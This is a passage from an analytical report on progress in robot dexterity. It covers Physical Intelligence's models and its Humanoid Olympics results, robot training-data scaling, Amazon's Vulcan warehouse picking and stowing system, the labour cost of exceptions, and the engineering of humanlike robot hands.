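Robots fall much further behind people as garments get harder to fold. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence's robots take about five times as long as a person to fold towels, at least ten times as long to fold jeans, and about twenty times as long to fold a T-shirt that starts inside out.

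### One model instead of many specialists

The policies trained with Recap were specialists, each fine-tuned for one task. π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, is a single model with about 5 billion parameters that performs all of these tasks without further training. Ai and colleagues found that it matched the specialists' success rates on laundry, espresso and boxes. On the harder laundry task, it also folded more garments per hour than the specialist.

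The company calls the model steerable because the prompt can specify how to do a task as well as what to do. Each training recording has labels for its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. In use, the prompt specifies high speed, top quality and no mistakes, so the model can learn from slow or failed attempts without reproducing them by default. The prompt can also include a generated picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

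Part of this success comes from the specialists, because the training data included recordings of them at work. Performance dropped when Ai and colleagues left out recordings of earlier policies. π0.7 shows that one model can learn skills that specialists gained through practice on individual tasks, which makes each new skill easier to distribute. It is not evidence that such practice has become unnecessary.

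Ai and colleagues also had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and heavier than the arms used to collect the folding data. The training data included other tasks on the UR5e arms, but no laundry. Surprisingly, the model succeeded 80% of the time, close to the 80.6% achieved by ten experienced operators who had folded shirts by remote control on the smaller robot but never on the UR5e arms.

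This weakens one assumption behind slow forecasts, that each new robot will need its own large set of demonstrations for every task. It does not mean that the model folds as well as a person, because people fold much better with their own hands than through a pair of grippers.

### The data gap

If robots get better at folding through demonstrations and practice, forecasts of dexterity depend partly on how fast robot training data will grow. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots have far too little training data. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train large language models, and no comparable store of robot data exists.

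π0's 10,000 hours of training data amount to a little over one year. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist reported that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, reaching 100,000 years of data would take almost 1,700 years. If the total doubled every year, it would take about 12 years.

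The comparison is loose, however, because an hour of reading and an hour of folding contain different amounts of information, and nobody knows how many hours of manipulation a dexterous robot needs. A robot foundation model also starts with some relevant knowledge. The network it builds on has already learned from text and images what a sleeve is and where clean shirts go, though not how hard to pull on a sleeve.

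Variety in the training data may matter more than volume. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of its robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version did much worse on short tasks that were new to the model. A million hours of folding the same towel would therefore be much less useful than one would expect from the number of hours.

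Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then collecting data from them as they work. This would produce data quickly once robots are common, since a fleet of 120,000 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would record 100,000 years of experience in one year. Building such a fleet is difficult because the robots' policies have to be good enough before that data arrives.

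### Cheaper sources of data

Teleoperation is slow and needs a robot for every operator, so developers are looking for ways to record human skill without a robot. Some use handheld grippers or wearable devices, which capture a person's movements in a form that a robot can copy. Others use ordinary video of people's hands. Figure's home tests are the strongest evidence so far that pretraining on human behaviour helps.

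In *Dexterous Point Policy*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used no robot demonstrations. They reduced the human hand and the robot hand to six points each, the wrist and five fingertips, so that a movement recorded from a person could serve directly as a target for the robot. They pretrained on 240 hours of first-person video. For each task, they then recorded 500 bare-handed demonstrations, which took one worker about three hours.

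The resulting policy succeeded in 75% of trials with a real five-fingered hand, while a vision-language-action model succeeded in 1%. The tasks involved picking, placing and tool use, but not folding cloth. The 75% is the more informative number, since a baseline that almost never works is easy to beat. Pretraining on the video contributed 14 percentage points.

Video does not record force. When fingers close on a bottle, the points stop moving whether the grip is light or firm. Kim and colleagues had people label which fingertips were touching the object, and the robot pressed a little harder wherever the policy predicted contact. Without this addition, success fell to about 4%. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots work without force sensors, so cameras can make up for some missing touch data, but how much is disputed.

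Spoken instructions may be another easily collected source of training data. When Physical Intelligence asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task with no demonstrations in its robot data, the robot completed only part of it. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used those instructions to train a second policy that gives them automatically (Physical Intelligence, *π0.7*, 2026). This required no teleoperation, but it works only when the model can already perform each step.

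### What a scaling curve implies

Generalist's more important claim for forecasting was that its models improve predictably with data. It reported that the error in predicting the next action, measured on recordings held back from training, falls as a power law:

L(D) = (K/D)^α

Here D is the amount of pretraining data, L is the prediction error, and K and α are constants fitted to the measurements. The exponent α determines how much more data it takes to reduce the error by a given factor. If α were 0.2, halving the error would take 32 times as much data.

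A curve like this is evidence that more data still helps, and a company can use it to estimate how much the next large purchase of data will reduce prediction error. But it doesn't show when a robot will fold shirts successfully 99% of the time. In the example of a fold with 400 decisions, if halving the prediction error also halved the rate of mistakes from 0.1% to 0.05%, the share of flawless attempts would rise from 67% to 82%. However, there are several reasons why mistakes might not fall in proportion to prediction error.

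The held-back recordings contain only situations that operators got into, but a robot also has to handle those its own policy leads to. The error is also averaged over every moment of a task, and most moments are easy, so a policy could improve on all of those and still miss the one grasp that decides whether the fold succeeds. The error can rise for harmless reasons too, such as folding the right sleeve when the operator in the recording chose the left.

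The experiment by Kim and colleagues is an extreme case. The recordings did not include force, so a policy that predicted only fingertip positions could have matched them almost perfectly and still dropped the object.

Ai and colleagues measured performance on the task itself, which matters more, as they added laundry data. They ranked their demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Models trained with labels for speed and quality kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average demonstration got worse. Without the labels, adding the weaker demonstrations could make the robot worse at folding.

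## The humanoid Olympics, a test on everyday tasks

In September 2025 Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of fifteen chores, and offered a medal to the first robot to do each one. The World Humanoid Robot Games, where robots kickboxed, had disappointed him because people want robots to help around the house. He also thought laundry videos gave the wrong impression, because folding towels and T-shirts happens to suit current training methods, and a robot that can do it may still be unable to do most other chores.

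The list has five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. The table shows who had done each task by early 2026, when Holson published a second, harder list.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Go through a self-closing push door: unclaimed | Go through a self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
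| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Unlock a door with a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange without tools: unclaimed |
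| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

An entry had to be an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

### Why the tasks looked hard

Holson saw four weaknesses in robots that learn from demonstrations. The person steering the robot usually couldn't feel how hard it was pushing, so the demonstrations were poor examples of how to control force. Steering individual fingers was also difficult, and most robots did little more than open and close a gripper. Holson had experienced this with a robot he worked on in 2008, which had a hand with 22 degrees of freedom on one arm and a large two-finger gripper on the other. He ended up using the gripper for most tasks.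 Robots also had almost no sense of touch, and he guessed from videos that they were precise only to within about 1 to 3 cm.

None of this matters much for handling a towel, so he picked tasks where it should matter. To spread peanut butter, the robot has to keep its grip on the knife when the knife meets resistance. In the key task, someone drops a ring with at least two keys into the robot's palm, and the robot has to line up the right key and turn it in the lock without putting the ring down. Peeling an orange takes strong, precise fingertips. The wet tasks were hard because water damages most robots.

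Holson also guessed when robots would manage some of the tasks. He expected a robot to get through the round-knob door by December, and IHMC Robotics won that medal in October with a time of 18 seconds. He guessed three to ten years for the dress shirt. He later told Scientific American that he had expected even the most difficult tasks to take a year or a year and a half, which doesn't fit his guess for the shirt.

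### What Physical Intelligence's robots did

Physical Intelligence published its results on 22 December, about three months after the challenge. According to the company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), it fine-tuned its latest model, based on π0.6, rather than running a focused research project. Most of the work was collecting demonstrations, which took under nine hours for most tasks.

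The company describes ten successes. Scientific American counts eleven, apparently including an orange that the robot peeled with a tool. The company did not count the orange because it broke the rules. Some of the ten tasks were slightly easier than Holson's versions. For example, the robot picked up the key from a table, and some robots were fixed in place, though a mobile base would probably not have made those tasks much harder.

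The robots were slow but mostly within Holson's limit of ten times human time. Rivière and Denain estimate that using the key took about five times as long as a person needs, and folding an inside-out T-shirt about twenty times as long. The T-shirt estimate exceeds the limit, but Holson did not list that medal as unclaimed, so either he folded slowly himself or he was lenient.

The average success rate was 52%, and the average attempt got through 72% of its task. If a successful attempt counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts got through about 42% of the task on average, so many of them failed before the last step.

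A contest like this is a weak test of reliability, because one good video is enough to win. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five tries, and one that succeeds only 10% of the time has a 90% chance in 22 tries. Physical Intelligence deserves credit for publishing the average, which the rules did not require.

For comparison, the company also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model that had no pretraining on robot data. It never completed a task, and its average progress was 9%. So a few hours of demonstrations were enough only because the main model had already learned a lot about handling objects from other tasks.

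### Which obstacles robots overcame

Robots got past most of Holson's obstacles without the hardware he thought they would need. The newsletter post *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints an assessment that appears to be his own. He had assumed that peanut butter and window cleaning needed force feedback, that keys and socks needed many-fingered hands, and that cleaning a gripper needed a robot that could safely get wet. He wrote that he was wrong about all three, because Physical Intelligence used only cameras and pincer grippers.

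Holson told Scientific American that the robot judges how hard to spread peanut butter by watching the knife and the bread. He had thought using the key would require force sensing too, but more demonstrations were enough.

Precision improved the most. Holson suspected from the start that the limit of 1 to 3 cm came more from the people steering the robots than from the policies, and later work supports him. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), robots practised only the most delicate part of each of four tasks, while a small network learned by reinforcement to adjust the main model's movements. One task was driving a screw about 3 mm wide, which had to be aligned to within a millimetre. Another was plugging in an Ethernet cable, and training for it took 15 minutes of robot data, or two hours including resets. Afterwards, half of the robot's attempts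 with the cable were faster than any of the human operators' demonstrations.

Finger control is less clearly solved. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool, so two of the five gold tasks were impossible for it. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era said its robot had peeled an orange by hand, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives the time as 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot with its tool. Xingdong Era also reported unlocking a door in 49 seconds instead of 66, and turning a sock inside out after 120 demonstrations instead of 176.

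All three of Xingdong Era's times beat Physical Intelligence's by at least 25%, the margin that Holson requires from a challenger. But the company reported these times itself, and a best time, like a video, shows little about reliability. If the orange result holds up, it matters more, because it fills one of the three gaps in the table.

Touch remains an open question because none of the tasks that robots completed turned out to need it. Holson said nobody knows yet how a robot could find keys in a pocket, where a camera can't show them. As of early 2026, nobody had claimed the original version of the key task, in which the robot has to shift the keys within one hand.

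Holson writes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that robots at that point had "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". His second list therefore includes tasks where patience doesn't help, such as catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail and throwing a yo-yo. Readers had complained that robots could pass the cleaning tasks by waving a sponge around, so he now requires a robot to clean up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue.

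Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids at the August 2026 games broke sprint records but still struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. The roboticist Jonathan Roberts considers the non-sporting events the true test of how useful humanoids are becoming. He thinks the hardest part is noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next.

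### One lock or any lock

To use a key, a robot has to grip it firmly, turn it the right way round, insert it accurately to within perhaps a millimetre, and then twist it. Physical Intelligence's robots did this with both a lockbox and a door.

The demonstrations don't show that the robots could open other locks. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. A policy can learn from a few hours of training demonstrations that the key should end up vertical and at a certain height. That is enough for one door, but at a new door a robot has to find the keyhole, see which way the slot runs, and work out which key fits.

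The Epoch report's version of the task rules out this shortcut by requiring that all the keys and locks be new to the robot. Rivière and Denain found no demonstration of a robot succeeding at this version. They also point out that a robot that can open only one lock has no obvious use.

Holson agrees that the results may not transfer. He told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. At that rate, the nine hours of demonstrations for one lock might become 90 hours for similar locks and 900 hours for most locks in most lighting.

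If a household robot needed 200 skills at 900 hours each, it would need 180,000 hours of data, which is a lot, but less than the 270,000 hours in Generalist's training data. A third step of generalization would multiply the total by ten, to 1.8 million hours. Holson's factor of ten is only an impression, and training on many skills together should reduce the total because the skills overlap. Still, the estimate suggests that the amount of data a household robot needs depends much more on how many steps of generalization it requires than on how many chores it does.

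### Tasks that require more transfer

Robots can't easily pass some everyday tasks by practising on one set of objects. Rivière and Denain rated four such tasks in February 2026, when no robot had fully completed any of them.

They placed **furniture assembly** at the early research stage. The robot has to build a piece comparable to an IKEA dressing table, sturdy enough for normal use, in at most four times as long as an average person would take. It must not have trained on that model of furniture. The closest attempt was by a robot at Berkeley that held planks in position while a person did all the screwing. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles. Physical Intelligence's screwdriver experiment, a month later, shows that a robot can learn the step the person did at Berkeley. But that robot practised with one kind of screw, and it did not have to work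 out from a leaflet which part came next.

**Connecting cables inside a PC** was one level higher, at significant limits in the lab. The robot must connect at least three types of cable in a standard case, and the computer must then start. Robots had already done much of this where there was more room. One system inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids insert connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed, which is more impressive because these cables twist and sag. Later work by Physical Intelligence made insertion much faster, but its ports were also easy to reach. Inside a case, the robot's hand may block its view of the socket, and the robot has to route each cable around other parts. Since robots can now learn a precise insertion within hours, access and routing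 are probably the larger obstacles.

**Cooking** was also at the early research stage. The robot has to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and learn new recipes from a few demonstrations. Professional chefs use a robot called Zippy to cook meat at about 60% of human speed, but people peel and cut the ingredients first. Other robots had made an omelette or cooked shrimp. Rivière and Denain knew of no general-purpose robot that had made pasta or a salad, or learned a new recipe by building on earlier ones.

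The best later evidence on cooking comes from π0.7, which can peel vegetables without fine-tuning for that task. Ai and colleagues also checked how new the model's air fryer task was. After a lot of searching, they found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer's basket and some related data from a public dataset. None of these looked much like what the robot did in the test, so its performance is fairly good evidence of transfer. The search also shows how hard it is to establish that a task is new when the training data is very large, even for the company that collected it.

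Robots still had significant limits in the lab at **cleaning a whole kitchen**, although they had demonstrated most parts of the task. The robot has to load and start the dishwasher, clean and put away other items, and clear debris from the cooking surfaces. Figure's robot could load a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, but it did not handle forks or knives. Physical Intelligence's robots could wipe counters and wash a pan. Some of their cleaning took place in unfamiliar homes, though the company did not claim that they had washed the pan in one. No single robot had done all three parts.

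Cleaning a kitchen is also a long task. Figure's Helix 02 model, which the company announced shortly before the Epoch report, carried out a four-minute task with 61 actions. A robot that can't recover from errors needs 98.9% reliability per action to finish such a task half the time. Physical Intelligence said it added a memory system in March 2026 for tasks of more than ten minutes. Neither result addresses the variation that Rivière and Denain thought might be harder than a new kitchen, such as dried food or a dishwasher that is already nearly full. Figure's September test in 30 unfamiliar homes did not include cleaning kitchens.

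### What a forecaster should learn from fast success

Holson's main error was underestimating how quickly robots could learn a specified task. The results are strong evidence of fast learning because Physical Intelligence did not choose the tasks, it spent only hours collecting data for most of them, and the model without robot pretraining failed completely. A new skill now seems likely to take a research team about a week rather than a year, at least for tasks that suit a camera and a gripper.

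The results are much weaker evidence about generality, because robots could have produced these videos whether or not their skills transfer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that robots will work reliably in unfamiliar homes within five years. She might give the Olympic results a 90% chance if robots will reach that point and a 60% chance if they won't. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise only to 27%. Suppose instead that a robot opened nine out of ten locks it had never seen, and she gave that result a 50% chance if robots will reach that point and a 5% chance if they won't. Her estimate should then rise from 20% to 71%. These numbers are invented, but the lock result should clearly change her estimate much more, even though the video would look almost the same.

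Success rates are also hard to compare when the tasks and the amount of practice differ. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's AI Index finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. This is compatible with Physical Intelligence's 52% success rate, since the company had collected demonstrations for each task it tested. A forecast about "household tasks" should therefore specify whether the robot may practise with the objects and in the rooms used for the test.

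Generality matters most for humanoids because, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes, their appeal is that they could take over existing jobs without anyone changing how the work is done. A humanoid loses that appeal if it needs nine hours of demonstrations for every new lock.

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and he now says at least six. He shortened his estimate because he hadn't expected robots to do useful things in human spaces so soon, even in demonstrations. He didn't go below six because reliability and safety still take years. The dress shirt was the only task he originally guessed would take three to ten years, and it was still unclaimed when he published his second list.

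## Warehouse picking robots and what made them reliable

Of the eleven manipulation tasks in the Epoch report, picking varied items in warehouses is the only one that robots already do in commercial production. Robots were very bad at it in 2015, when Amazon launched a contest called the Amazon Picking Challenge.

### From the contest to the warehouse

*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot in the first contest handled about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person handles about 400 an hour, with very few errors, on a more complex version of the task. The next year's winner, described in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016), reached about 100 an hour.

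In 2017, teams saw half of the 32 items only 45 minutes before their run. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, reports that the winning method succeeded in 72% of grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt, or about 86 successful picks an hour. The rules changed between contests, so these numbers don't form a trend. The best robots were still about four times slower than people.

Amazon had already found a way to use robots without solving picking. In 2012 it bought Kiva, whose low mobile robots carry whole shelves to a worker, who takes out the item by hand. By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, but only a few thousand were arms that handle goods or packages, according to the Chinese article *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (虎嗅网, 2026).

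One of these arms, Robin, uses suction cups to lift packages from a pile on a conveyor. In a production test published in 2023, it succeeded in 93.7% of about 1.16 million picks when a learned model chose the grasp, compared with 92.3% for the best hand-written rule. By then, Robin had handled more than two billion packages. A robot can therefore be commercially useful even if it fails more than 6% of the time, presumably because a package that slips off usually stays within reach.

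### How Vulcan works

Single products are harder to handle than packages, especially in Amazon's storage pods. A pod is a fabric bookcase about 2.5 metres tall, divided into bins that typically hold two to eight items of various kinds. Elastic bands across the front stop items falling out while the pod moves. Vulcan, which Amazon introduced in 2025, has one system that stows new stock in these pods and another that picks items from them for orders.

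*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the stowing system. A person unpacks and checks incoming items and puts them on a conveyor that feeds three robots. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph its bins, and neural networks estimate the free space behind the bands. One machine pulls the bands aside with a hook. A robot arm then brings the item to the bin, holding it between two paddles with conveyor belts on their inner surfaces. A thin aluminium plank on the same end effector pushes the bin's contents aside, and the belts feed the item into the gap.

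A sensor at the base of the plank measures contact forces. During a sweep, the robot pushes the contents sideways with a chosen force while it controls the plank's position in the other directions. The distance the plank travels shows how much room there is. If the gap is too narrow, the robot keeps the item and sends it back to wait for another bin.

Force sensing mainly corrects a bias in the camera's estimates. Cameras can't show how far a pile of clothes will compress, so estimates from images alone were 36 mm too low on average. Adding force measurements from an earlier sweep of the same bin reduced that bias to 0.15 mm. Individual estimates remained imprecise, with the standard deviation falling only from 40 mm to 34 mm. Soft items also transmit force poorly, and the robot sometimes failed to notice that one had missed the bin.

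The stowing robot can avoid many difficult cases because it has up to 32 waiting items and 52 bins to choose from. To compare options, its software can estimate the stowing rate that would follow from each:

expected rate = p(N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p)N/(T + t₀)

Here N is the number of items stowed so far, T is the time taken, p is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, and t₁ and t₀ are the durations of a successful and a failed attempt. Suppose the robot has stowed 20 items in five minutes, a rate of 240 an hour. Given the average results Hudson and colleagues report, placing an item straight into free space raises the expected rate to about 242, while sweeping the contents aside first lowers it to about 236. The robot should therefore fill the free space before it starts sweeping the contents aside. In a trial, the robot stowed 326 items an hour using learned estimates of p, t₁ and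 t₀, compared with 308 using a simpler rule.

The picking system has less choice, because a customer has ordered a particular product. It uses a suction cup with a camera beside it, and it checks the contents of the bin ten times a second while it pulls. Before Amazon's software sends the robot a pod, a program checks photographs of the bin for four conditions: the item is identifiable, nothing blocks it, there is room to lift it over the lip of the bin, and it has a surface that suction can hold. Requests that fail the check go to people. If the robot can't find a safe grasp when the pod arrives, or can't open the bands, it releases the pod and the software reassigns the request to a person.

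### What Amazon measured

Human observers classified 100,000 stowing attempts in an active warehouse. The robot succeeded in 85.9% of them. In another 9.3% it failed but kept hold of the item, so it lost only time. The remaining 4.8% were defects, mostly items that fell on the floor, and 0.24% of attempts damaged something. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor.

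Picking was less reliable overall. From January to March 2025, the system received 6,561 requests that had already passed the check. It rejected 19.4% because it could not plan a grasp or a way to open the bands. It attempted 5,157 picks and succeeded in 90.9%, so it completed about 71% of the requests. Most failed attempts left the item in the bin, but about 3% of attempts caused other problems, such as pulling out a neighbouring item.

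These results fall short of the standard of over 99% reliability that Rivière and Denain set for this task. Their evidence that warehouse robots meet it comes from interviews with roboticists. Even excluding attempts that failed harmlessly, Vulcan's defect rates in early 2025 were 3% to 5%. Vulcan may well have improved since, but Amazon's own papers are better evidence that it is useful in production than that it is 99% reliable. Amazon estimates that Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of item the company stores, at speeds comparable to those of workers, according to Chain Store Age. The measured stowing speeds support the claim about speed.

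### Vulcan's status in 2026

Amazon has expanded Vulcan more slowly than it planned. Leonida (2025) reported in *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* that a trial in Spokane, Washington, had grown from six robots to 30. Hogg (2025) wrote in Fortune that Amazon would roll out Vulcan further in the United States and Germany in 2026, and globally after that. But in October 2026, Amazon's robotics vice president Scott Dresser said he expected wider use of Vulcan in 2027. The company still expected to more than double its total number of robot arms during 2026.

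An announcement is weak evidence that a warehouse robot will stay in use. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, an Amazon system that coordinated several arms. Four months later, Amazon added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay, though it would keep the underlying technology.

### Why warehouses came first

Warehouse picking is a narrow task. Amazon's Vulcan only has to put items into bins or take them out, and it never has to work out what to do in an unfamiliar room. The stowing robot uses a small set of programmed behaviours. Vulcan does have to handle objects it hasn't seen before, because a single Amazon warehouse can hold more than a million different products and new ones arrive all the time.

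Amazon also redesigned the robot's surroundings so that the robot would need less dexterity. A person stowing an item holds back the bands and shifts the contents with one hand while inserting the item with the other. Hudson and colleagues acknowledge that people are still faster at the work inside the bin. The robots nearly match people's overall speed because separate machines open the bands, turn the items and fetch the next one, often at the same time. When picked items kept falling on the floor, the engineers put a movable conveyor under the bin to catch them instead of building a hand with a better grip.

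Changing the storage can help even more. atomsfrontier's *The Box Does Half the Picking* contrasts Vulcan with Amazon's other approach of storing goods in containers that suit robots. Gravity holds neighbouring items in place when a robot lifts one straight up, but friction can drag them out when it pulls one sideways from a pod. Amazon could not easily give up its existing pods, so it had to build a more capable robot for them.

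Robots recover from many of the remaining errors because they can easily try again. Park and colleagues found that letting the robot adjust its grasp and retry raised picking success from 86% to 91%. In stowing, the item usually stays in the gripper after a failed attempt, and the robot can just as well put it in another bin.

Finally, people handle the exceptions. Aaron Parness, who leads the team behind Vulcan, told reporters, "I don't believe in 100% automation", according to Barchart. Screening out hard cases early is important because each time the robot fails to find a plan, the pod makes an extra trip to a person, which can congest the warehouse floor. Without the check on photographs, the picking robot failed to find a plan for more than 60% of requests.

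### What a 1% exception rate costs

Human help is affordable only if exceptions are rare. If a site handles V items a day, a fraction e of them need help, and each exception takes a person t minutes, exceptions take V × e × t minutes of labour a day. With 100,000 items, a 1% exception rate and two minutes per exception, that is 2,000 minutes, or about four eight-hour shifts.

The table applies this to stowing 100,000 items. It assumes that one person feeds three robots, as in Amazon's system, and that each robot stows 224 items an hour. The two minutes per exception are a guess, and the table leaves out maintenance.

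| Method | Shifts to stow or feed robots | Shifts for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stow by hand | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| Robots, 5.6 exceptions per 100 items stowed | 19 | 23 | 42 |
| Robots, 1 exception per 100 | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| Robots, 1 exception per 1,000 | 19 | 0.4 | 19 |

The rate of 5.6 per 100 corresponds to the defects Hudson and colleagues measured. On these assumptions, robots that stow almost as fast as people would save less than a fifth of the labour, because people would spend so much time picking things up off the floor. Cutting exceptions to 1% would raise the saving to more than half. Below that, greater reliability would save little more until a robot could also do the unpacking and checking.

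This is why Hudson and colleagues want to focus on defects as they expand the system, even though unproductive attempts are nearly twice as common. It also makes a single success rate a poor measure of a robot's value, because a developer could raise it by reducing harmless misses and hardly change the number of people needed.

### Trucks, parcels and battery connectors

Boston Dynamics' Stretch is a better example of a mature product than Vulcan. It unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto a conveyor at sites such as GAP warehouses. Rivière and Denain estimate that it costs $300,000 to $500,000 and works faster than people. Boxes have flat sides, so the task needs much less dexterity than picking from a pod. An employee still has to bring the robot to the right place. The figure of over 99% reliability, possibly 99.9%, fits Stretch better than Vulcan, but it comes from interviews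 rather than a published count.

Figure's humanoid sorted parcels in an hour-long uncut video, turning them so that a scanner could read their barcodes and spreading out crumpled plastic ones. Figure claimed 95% accuracy. Rivière and Denain estimate that the robot was about four times slower than an average worker, and in February 2026 they knew of no commercial use of the skill. An uncut hour is much better evidence than a short clip, but at 95% accuracy, a robot handling 300 parcels an hour would make 15 errors an hour. Figure's later results in homes are for different tasks, so they don't show whether its parcel sorting has improved.

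CATL already uses its humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs, but their 99% reliability is the company's own claim. At that rate, if a pack needed 20 connections and failures were independent, about 18% of packs would have at least one failure. That is tolerable if the robot detects the failure and tries again, but an undetected loose connector could ruin an expensive battery.

### How much would dexterity add in factories?

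Rivière and Denain describe a disagreement about how valuable more capable robots would be in manufacturing. One view is that factories have already divided their work between specialised machines and people who mainly supply judgement, leaving few jobs where dexterity is the only obstacle to automation. On this view, better robot hands would be useful but not transformative. The opposing view is that cheaper, more general robots would let smaller manufacturers automate work that doesn't justify a custom assembly line.

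The cases above give some support to the opposing view. Workers in Amazon's warehouses stow more than 14 billion items a year by hand, even though few companies could better afford custom machinery. CATL's use of humanoids suggests that large factories also have some handwork that conventional automation has not replaced. Neither case shows how common such work is.

The argument is stronger for small and varied production, because the cost of designing a machine is spread over fewer products. Suppose a custom machine for one assembly step costs $200,000 to design. That adds 10 cents to each product in a run of two million, but $100 to each in a run of 2,000. If a general robot could learn the step for $10,000, the cost in the smaller run would fall to $5 per product, plus the robot's running costs.

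This saving depends on how easily the robot learns a new job. If every new product required months of data collection and rearranged equipment, a general robot would lose most of its advantage. For one unchanging task, a purpose-built machine would usually still be better. Exceptions such as jammed parts also matter, though perhaps less than in a large warehouse, because a workshop with one robot usually has someone nearby during the day who can fix them. To run overnight, the same robot would have to be much more reliable, or someone would have to stay with it.

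## Building humanlike hands for robots such as Atlas and Optimus

Warehouse robots can manage with suction cups and paddles because their owners choose the bins and conveyors. A humanoid has to use drills, door handles and kitchen drawers as they are, and nearly all of these suit a human hand. Companies are therefore trying to build mechanical hands of about the same size and ability. Boston Dynamics, which makes Atlas, and Tesla, which makes Optimus, have chosen quite different designs.

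### Gears, heat and impacts

A human hand has about 20 to 22 functional degrees of freedom, according to Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026), a survey of Chinese products. It can thread a needle, and a typical young man's hand can squeeze with more than 400 newtons of force. Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist* describes the main difficulty as building a robot hand that matches these qualities and can also lift heavy objects and survive hitting a table.

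Small electric motors spin fast but turn weakly. Suppose a fingertip has to press with 22 newtons, as the fingers of Robonaut 2, a humanoid that went to the International Space Station in 2011, can do. If the finger is 9 cm long, the joint at its base needs a torque of 22 × 0.09, or about 2 newton-metres. A motor small enough for a hand might supply 0.02. A reducer, which is gearing that trades speed for turning force, makes up the difference:

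joint torque = N × η × motor torque

joint speed = motor speed / N

Here N is the gear ratio and η is the fraction of the torque left after friction. Without friction, N would have to be 100, and a motor turning 6,000 times a minute would close the finger through 90 degrees in a quarter of a second. If η is 0.7, N has to be about 143, and the same movement takes a little over a third of a second.

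High gearing makes a joint less backdrivable, or harder for an outside force to move. A gear ratio of N multiplies the motor rotor's effective inertia at the joint by N². At a ratio of 100, a rotor with an inertia of 1 g·cm² adds 10,000 g·cm², about seven times the inertia of a 50-gram finger. If the hand hits a table, the gear teeth take much of the blow because the rotor can't speed up fast enough for the joint to give. At a ratio of 10, the same rotor would add less than a tenth of the finger's inertia, but the motor would have to produce ten times as much torque.

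Heat also limits grip strength. A motor needs current to hold an object even when nothing moves. Torque is proportional to current, but heat is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the grip force quadruples the heat. A finger has little surface area through which to lose that heat. A joint that can't be backdriven avoids this problem, since friction keeps it in place with the motor off.

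### Motors in the fingers or in the forearm

Many of the strongest muscles that move human fingers are in the forearm and pull on tendons. Robot designers can copy this arrangement. Robonaut 2's hand has 12 degrees of freedom, and its 16 finger motors are in a forearm about 13 cm across. The hand needs more motors than degrees of freedom because a tendon can pull but not push.

Moving the motors out of the hand makes it lighter. Gasgoo reports that the cable-driven Pantheon Hand 20 weighs 290 grams and grips with 500 newtons, while the Linker Hand O30, which has a drive unit in every joint, weighs 740 grams. However, the 290-gram figure presumably excludes the motors, which the arm still has to carry.

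Tendons lose force to friction wherever they bend. If the motor pulls with a force T and the tendon bends through a total angle θ (in radians) on its way to the fingertip, the force that arrives is

T × e^(−μθ)

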